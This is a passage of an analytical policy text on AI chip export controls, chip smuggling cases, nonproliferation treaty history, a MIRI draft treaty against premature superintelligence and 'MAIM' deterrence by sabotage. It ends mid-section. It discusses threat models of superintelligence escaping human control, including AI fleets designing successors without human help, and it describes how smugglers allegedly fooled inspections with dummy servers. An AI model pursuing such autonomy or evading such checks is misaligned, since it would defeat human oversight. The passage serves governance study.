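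The damage from this sale is uncertain. American officials claimed that the machines had made Soviet submarines much quieter, but quieter submarines had begun to appear before the machines arrived. Norwegian investigators also found that firms in other CoCom countries, including France, had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment in the 1970s. The case shows how much an alliance's export controls depend on its least careful member, since the Soviet Union needed only one government to believe a false description of the machines.

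### The Khan network

CoCom at least dealt with governments that had agreed to the rules. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built a network of private suppliers, many of them in countries with weak export laws.

In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and helped the country buy parts from European firms. Export lists at the time covered complete centrifuges but few of their components, so some of these sales were legal. From the late 1980s his network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A broker in Dubai handled orders, and a factory in Malaysia made precision parts. The company that owned the factory later said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

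Intelligence agencies exposed the network. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. How much the Pakistani army knew is still disputed.

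In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to pass laws against such sales (Resolution 1540), but Malaysia did not have a comprehensive export-control law until 2010. The controls that Khan evaded may still have delayed his customers. Iran made its first purchases from the network in 1987 and did not enrich uranium in a working chain of centrifuges until 2006. Poor management and a shortage of engineers probably explain part of that delay.

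### Why so few companies make AI chips

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and their production depends on TSMC and ASML. Having so few suppliers also makes it practical to track the chips. These firms dominate mainly because a newcomer would have to spend enormous sums over many years before selling anything.

ASML's best lithography machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. They produce this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focus it with some of the smoothest mirrors in the world. The company and its suppliers needed about two decades to turn the idea into a commercial product. A factory that uses these machines costs around $20 billion, and its engineers learn to avoid defects largely by making large numbers of chips. Programmers have written AI software for Nvidia's processors since 2007, so a rival chip designer has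 to offer a good chip and also persuade customers to rewrite their code.

The Netherlands has not let ASML sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Chinese factories use an older generation of equipment, which can make fairly advanced chips but with more steps and more waste.

### How the American rules changed

The United States began broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly:

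| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools going to China |
| October 2023 | A wider range of chips, and licences for many more countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Stricter checks by chip factories; a worldwide licensing plan, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration abandons the AI Diffusion Rule |
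| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD may sell weaker chips to China for a 15 per cent share of revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of the stronger H200 for a 25 per cent share |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies; licences for Southeast Asia |

Several of these changes were responses to legal workarounds by companies. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS dropped the connection speed criterion in 2023 and adopted performance density, which is computing power relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 and allowed it again a few months later.

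The United States also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. The December 2024 revision extended that claim to more foreign-made items, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Reagan had failed with a similar claim over the pipeline, but chipmakers depend far more on American tools and software than pipeline builders did.

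Chipmakers also have to know who they are making chips for. In 2024 analysts opened a Huawei processor and found silicon that TSMC had made. TSMC had supplied it to another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for chipmakers that take orders like Sophgo's.

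The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Officials chose these countries because they saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up in China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it sent and to whom. The United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

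### What prosecutors allege

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. The three were Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and say it would use them itself. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. They have not said how much of the $2.5 billion went there in total, although news reports often treat the whole sum as smuggled.

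The indictment also alleges that the defendants tried to defeat inspections by filling warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, and that a security camera filmed people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If the allegations are true, the servers the team counted did not work, and switching on a few chosen at random would have been a better check.

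Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November and agreed to testify if asked. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large. The case against both Liaw and Chang remains unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive has said the defendants deceived the company as well, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

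On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024, including some to the Chinese government. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, his paperwork named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where servers could be shipped without a licence at the time. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment, and no court has tested the charges. The November rule would now require a licence for most shipments on that route.

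Prosecutors describe much the same pattern in other cases. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, compared the Super Micro and Lui cases with two others and counted about $974 million in diverted goods and payments. The other two involved a Florida company with a real-estate name but no completed property deals, and a Texas company that a US attorney called a shell. Both were American, so an American address alone is a poor reason to trust a buyer. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had reached China, EconoTimes reported.

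Nobody has charged Nvidia. Officials told Bloomberg the company should have noticed that the Super Micro defendants' customer lacked the data-centre space for so many servers. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country "is an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Nvidia also said that American companies follow the law as written and that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers have no need to smuggle. But people have allegedly risked 20 years in prison to supply those buyers, which suggests that some buyers still see a need for smuggling.

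In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to senators that smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips. He thought this happened far down the supply chain, through "our customer's customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had sent the company subpoenas, but that a person familiar with the investigations said Nvidia was not a target.

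The senators were especially interested in Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. Huang had resigned in November after admitting a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. American officials suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The United States began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. BIS did not add the company to the Entity List, which bars most sales of American technology to listed companies, until November 2026, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

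### How many chips get through

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly scattered reports of deals, and nobody knows what share of all deals they cover.

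American officials believe that at least 115,000 restricted chips have reached China, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Engadget. That number matches the capacity of dozens of data centres that Chinese operators were planning in western China. The officials have not published how they reached this estimate, and the plans show only how many chips the operators hoped to buy, which may differ from the number that arrived.

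The court cases offer a rough check. One of Lui's alleged orders was for 27 servers, for a total of about $7.6 million. If each held eight chips, as such servers usually do, the price was about $35,000 per chip. At that price, the $974 million in Dennis's four cases would buy about 28,000 chips, or a quarter of the officials' minimum. The true number is probably smaller, since some of the equipment contained newer, more expensive chips. Even so, 28,000 is close to the 29,000 chips a state would need to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days.

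BIS has few people to enforce the rules. It employs between 500 and 600 people, and in 2024 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Its budget was about $191 million in 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. The purchases in the Super Micro case came to more than ten times the agency's annual budget. More inspectors would raise the probability of detection, and because chips are so valuable, a modest budget increase could prevent diversions worth many times what it cost.

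### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use AI chips without importing them by renting time on them in a foreign data centre over the internet. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

For years, American export controls did not restrict renting out computing power. BIS had advised that this was a service outside its rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. Under the November 2026 rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies elsewhere whose parent is based in one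 of those countries. Data centres that already rent out more than this amount have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit allows roughly 750 of them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, taken from TechCrunch. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese firm can therefore still rent enough chips to serve customers or do small experiments, but not to train a frontier model in one place.

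Courts may not accept the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed new powers. According to the agency's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A data centre could cite both facts in a challenge to the rule.

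Data centres will also struggle to apply the rule, because they must find out who ultimately owns each customer. A foreign operator that earns most of its income from Chinese clients has little reason to investigate thoroughly, so under the rule exporters should treat missing customer information as a warning sign.

### Checking where a chip is

Several members of Congress want a way to locate exported chips. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The department could choose a location signal, as in the timing method described for AI treaties, but it could also accept audits or statements from the buyer instead.

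The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. On 30 November, it announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a processor's location for government audits and so provides at least a basic version of the tracking that the association had doubted was feasible.

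The bill was not yet law in early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Until the president signs it, Nvidia's requirement is only a condition the company sets for its customers and can withdraw.

The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) identified a weakness in the bill's audits in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The March draft called for "periodic" visits but did not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the Super Micro indictment supports her concern, because it describes people preparing dummy servers shortly before an inspection they knew about. Location signals would be harder to prepare for, but they would not identify who is using a chip. A processor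 in Malaysia could report its position correctly while a developer in Beijing used it.

### Did the controls slow China down?

Chinese developers have complained about the controls. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies also rent many chips abroad, which they would have less reason to do if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful. Singh reported a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow in China. If he is right, the controls have serious gaps, but the best Chinese developers still depend on American hardware.

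Huang argues that restrictions have not slowed China and mainly help Huawei. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to the Townhall article. Investors have also backed Huawei's competitors, such as Moore Threads, founded by a former Nvidia executive. Moore Threads raised about $1.1 billion when it listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and its shares rose 500 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

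These figures show that Chinese chipmakers are growing, but not how much of the growth the controls caused. China began investing heavily in its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, and its regulators have discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. The processor counts also don't measure quality.

The controls have probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers while giving Chinese chipmakers more customers. In the earlier formula, a ban on chips raises g, the growth of home supply, because domestic firms no longer have to compete with Nvidia. Controls on lithography machines and memory lower g, because those firms cannot expand as fast without them. A ban on chips alone therefore does most to encourage substitutes. Huawei's shipments grew by at most 90 per cent in a year, but China's demand for computing power has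 also been growing quickly.

Congress wants to tighten the restrictions on tools as well. The Match Act would require American officials to negotiate with allies first and then apply controls to foreign toolmakers directly. Leaders have also attached it to the defence bill. ASML, the Dutch toolmaker, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of an American policy. CoCom's European members often complained of bearing such costs.

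### Selling or denying

The argument for selling AI chips to China is that customers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will find it hard to switch, and that their money funds American research. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told reporters in 2025 that China would not accept degraded chips, so the United States should offer the most competitive ones it could, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Dependence also lets Washington threaten to cut off supply later, which it cannot do if it has already cut it off.

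But a chip adds to the buyer's computing power from the day it arrives, while the benefits of keeping the buyer dependent are slow and uncertain. China's subsidies make it fairly clear that it does not intend to stay dependent. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in the argument. In 2025 it led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have let American customers buy AI chips before China could.

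Revenue sharing gives the government a financial interest in chip sales too. If Nvidia sold China $10 billion worth of H200s, a 25 per cent share would bring in $2.5 billion, more than ten years of BIS's current budget. That income may make officials slower to refuse a licence, and the payment does not make the chips less useful to a foreign army. Other governments will also find it harder to believe that a control exists for security when a company can pay to get past it.

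By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China, less than a year after Trump approved the sales. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the quarter that ended in October. The AI Overwatch Act, the third measure attached to the defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had helped write its provisions on overseas data centres but had not endorsed the bill.

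Frequent reversals may be worse for the United States than consistently blocking or consistently allowing chip sales. Each time Washington reopens sales, Chinese developers gain computing power, and when it halts them again, Chinese buyers have another reason to choose Huawei. Consistent denial would at least have withheld the chips, and consistent sales might have kept some customers buying American chips.

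## Treaties, hold-outs and the use of force

Governments use export controls to withhold a technology from rivals. They can also use the same technology to reward states for joining a treaty, by selling it only to members. They need such rewards because no state has to join, and a state that stays out can benefit from the members' restraint.

Treaty members can also pay poorer states to comply, or refuse to buy from states that stay out. A powerful state can promise to protect one that gives up a weapon, though it may not keep the promise. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to surrender the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

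Trade limits on non-members become more powerful as a treaty gains members. Suppose joining costs a country 5 units a year, and staying out costs it 0.2 units a year for each member that refuses to trade with it. With 10 members, staying out costs 2 units, so the country stays out. Once there are more than 25 members, joining is cheaper. Governments can help a treaty reach that point by delaying its start until enough states have ratified it, so that no state bears the cost of joining alone.

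But if a treaty sets a demanding condition for taking effect, hold-outs can block it entirely. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later, nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, Russia and India.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used CFCs, which are cheap, stable chemicals, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich member countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments banned the chemicals almost completely.

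The Montreal Protocol took effect only after ratification by 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A state could avoid the trade ban without joining if it proved it was meeting the limits. Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, cut its use of CFCs largely to avoid the ban.

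Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out because substitutes would cost them more. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay for switching to substitutes, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol, and the world has since stopped producing about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers.

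Several things made limiting CFCs easier than most arms control. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. Chemists could develop substitutes, and DuPont expected to sell them, so it preferred a worldwide limit to an American one that would not have applied to its foreign competitors. The United States also had good reason to act whatever other countries did. Its government estimated that the Montreal Protocol's benefits to Americans, mostly from avoided skin cancers, would be more than a hundred times the cost.

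Scholars disagree about how much the incentives added. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that the trade limits were essential, though members rarely had to use them because the threat was enough. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found that the early cuts in CFCs looked much like what countries would have made voluntarily. The two views fit different countries. Rich states probably needed little persuading to make the first cuts, but China and India held out until those states offered money.

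Even the Montreal Protocol needed monitoring. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and they later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal factories, and emissions fell. A state that trains an AI model releases no comparable substance that other countries could detect from outside its borders.

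### Hold-outs and withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It allows nuclear weapons only to the five states that had tested one before 1967, and those five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Many of them also had American or Soviet protection, so they had less need for nuclear weapons of their own.

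In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine states have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may be one reason the number is so low, but the threat of sanctions and the superpowers' alliances also discouraged proliferation.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India objected that the treaty permanently divided the world into states that could have the bomb and states that could not. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan would not give up the bomb while India could build one. Israel was surrounded by hostile states and has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. The offer of civilian technology was not enough for these governments, which believed they needed the bomb to survive.

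The treaty's members also weakened the incentive to join it. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and they eventually agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India. India got civilian trade and kept its weapons, which made the reward for joining the treaty look less valuable to the states that had agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for it.

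A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that it had only one day's notice left to give. The Security Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

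This episode showed that a state can join a treaty, acquire equipment and training as a member in good standing, and keep both when it leaves. The NPT has no clause requiring a departing state to return what it received, a gap that also matters for AI.

### Osirak, 1981

If a state cannot be persuaded, its enemies may try to destroy what it is building. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The attack wrecked the reactor and killed ten Iraqis and a French engineer. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

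IAEA inspectors had access to Osirak, and French engineers were due to work there for years. Iraq could not easily have diverted plutonium under those conditions, although critics doubted that the inspections were frequent enough. After the attack, Saddam Hussein turned to enriching uranium at sites that no inspector visited. By one widely cited estimate, the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000.

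Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), who used Iraqi sources, concluded that Israel's attack turned a loose interest in nuclear weapons into a determined programme. But Hal Brands and David Palkki (2011) studied captured records and found that Saddam had long wanted a bomb to help him fight Israel. Their evidence supports Israel's fear of an Iraqi bomb more than its decision to attack. The best case for the attack is that it closed off the plutonium route to a bomb, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

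A strike can even speed up a programme. Suppose a state is four years from a bomb and a strike destroys two years' work, leaving it six years away at its current pace. If the state then works twice as fast, it will finish in three years, one year sooner than it would have without the strike.

States do not always restart a nuclear programme after an attack. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But Syria had depended on North Korean help and was in a civil war four years later, so it was less able than Iraq to start again.

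### Iraq, 2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying it was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. UN inspectors had returned four months earlier and visited hundreds of sites. Two weeks before the war, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, said he needed months to finish. The inspectors left just before the invasion.

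An American-led team then searched the country for more than a year. It found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles. It concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991, though Saddam hoped to restart it. Meanwhile, looters had stripped some of the sites that inspectors used to monitor. More than 300 tonnes of powerful explosives disappeared from one depot where the IAEA had sealed the bunkers.

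Before the Iraq War, the analyst Kenneth Pollack argued in *The Threatening Storm* (2002) that sanctions were collapsing and that only an invasion would stop Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons. George Lopez and David Cortright replied in 2004 that sanctions and inspections had already disarmed him. The postwar search supports their view of his weapons in 2003, but it doesn't show what he would have done if the sanctions had ended.

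Some American officials also credited the invasion with frightening Libya into giving up its weapons programmes that December. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock (2005) gave more weight to negotiations that had begun years earlier, under pressure from sanctions. Fear of invasion may have helped, but Libya also had a way to satisfy its accusers, while Saddam doubted that he had one.

### Iran, 2025 and after

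In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several leading Iranian scientists. Nine days later American bombers struck the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and two other sites. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by up to two years, while an early American intelligence assessment had put the delay at a few months.

The attacks wrecked thousands of centrifuges, but nobody could confirm what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that on the eve of the war Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors left the country in early July. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but they had lost track of the 60 per cent uranium.

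David Albright, a former weapons inspector, judged that the attacks had effectively destroyed Iran's enrichment programme and that rebuilding it would take a long time. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear programmes using satellite images, stressed what had survived, including the uranium. They were partly describing different things, since Iran could lose most of its ability to enrich and still keep enough uranium for several bombs.

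By spring 2026 the United States was at war with Iran again, and it still had to bargain over Iran's enriched uranium in the initial deal that June.

Iraq's most complete disarmament followed the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors spent years on the ground finding and destroying equipment that bombers had missed. Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor and the 2025 Israeli and US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites instead reduced what inspectors could see. A government that bombs a site therefore has to consider how it will learn what the targeted state does next.

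### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a full treaty text. The treaty would forbid anyone to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every intellectual task, until researchers know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they say that learning to build it safely could take decades.

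The treaty would regulate training by the amount of computing it uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the level at which the ban starts. Existing models could stay in use, and officials could exempt projects such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

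The draft treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. Working at 40 per cent of capacity, 16 H100s would take about five years to complete 10^24 FLOP. But the draft relies on an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training, including methods for splitting a run between small sites.

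An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a Coalition Technical Body would track chips and monitor data centres. Any member could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision.

This procedure has a serious weakness. The Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. Inspectors could police every other country, but they could inspect the two that matter most only with those countries' agreement. The Council also needs consensus to find that a member has broken the treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers and by expecting both powers to rely on their own intelligence agencies.

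#### Outsiders and violators

Treaty members could buy AI chips and run them under supervision. They would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, who could still rent time on monitored chips. This arrangement combines the trade limits of the Montreal Protocol with the NPT's offer of civilian technology. It could work on most states because few companies make advanced chips. However, China is already building its own supply chain.

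A member accused of a violation would have to reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. In most cases states would have to try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council before taking such actions. The attacker would publish its reasons, stop once the danger had passed, and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

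A state could take such action on "credible evidence" without the Council's permission, and the Council would review it afterwards. Members could also act against states that had never joined, although a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not agreed to it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but Israel made a similar argument about Osirak and the Security Council rejected it.

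The draft closes the gap that North Korea used. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it refused, the other members could treat its chips as a target. That threat would be believable against a small state, but much less so against the United States or China.

AI also differs from CFCs in ways that make a treaty harder. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, whereas Scher and colleagues estimate that if it paused AI alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Nothing can fully replace a more capable general-purpose model either, though specialised models would meet some of the demand. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign, and propose building up to the treaty in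 stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might threaten each other's AI projects without any treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect that a state about to gain control of superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage its project first. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear "mutual assured destruction".

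A state might begin its attacks by secretly corrupting a rival's training run, then attack its data centres openly over the internet, and bomb them or their power supply only as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a standoff could be the default outcome, but would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

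Unlike a state relying on nuclear deterrence, which threatens to retaliate after an attack, a state under MAIM would strike before its rival had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They use this difference to answer critics who say that sabotage is hard to attribute, arguing that the risk of losing its project may deter a developer, whoever carries out the sabotage.

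#### Detection

To deter a rival from building superintelligence, a state has to know when the rival is close. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and data centres is not enough, because a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm. American officials said they were surprised by DeepSeek-R1, which had needed much less computing power than they expected. A rival might also advance too quickly for spies to notice, or spread its work over many laboratories. Spies who watch a project can also steal from it, which makes the state being watched less willing to tolerate them.

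False alarms could be common. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is on the verge of superintelligence. Intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 90 per cent of cases where it was, and in 10 per cent of cases where it was not. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is right is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 32 per cent.

About two out of three attacks would then hit a project that posed no immediate threat, but a government that waited for better evidence might act too late.

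Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that agreed transparency would reduce intelligence errors. They are right that the fear would exist anyway. But a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work, as Iraq did after 1981, and hidden work produces more false alarms.

#### Red lines

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI development has no equivalent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that deterrence by sabotage assumes AI development will reach a point that outsiders can notice and interrupt before it produces much more capable systems.

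Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. David Abecassis of MIRI objected that such a process might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that more transparency would let states agree on an earlier line. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying exactly what would provoke it, and nobody has brought down the American power grid.

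That example is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. It also concerns an event that everyone would notice, whereas companies are likely to automate research gradually, with people still approving some decisions. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether a laboratory had crossed the line.

#### Escalation

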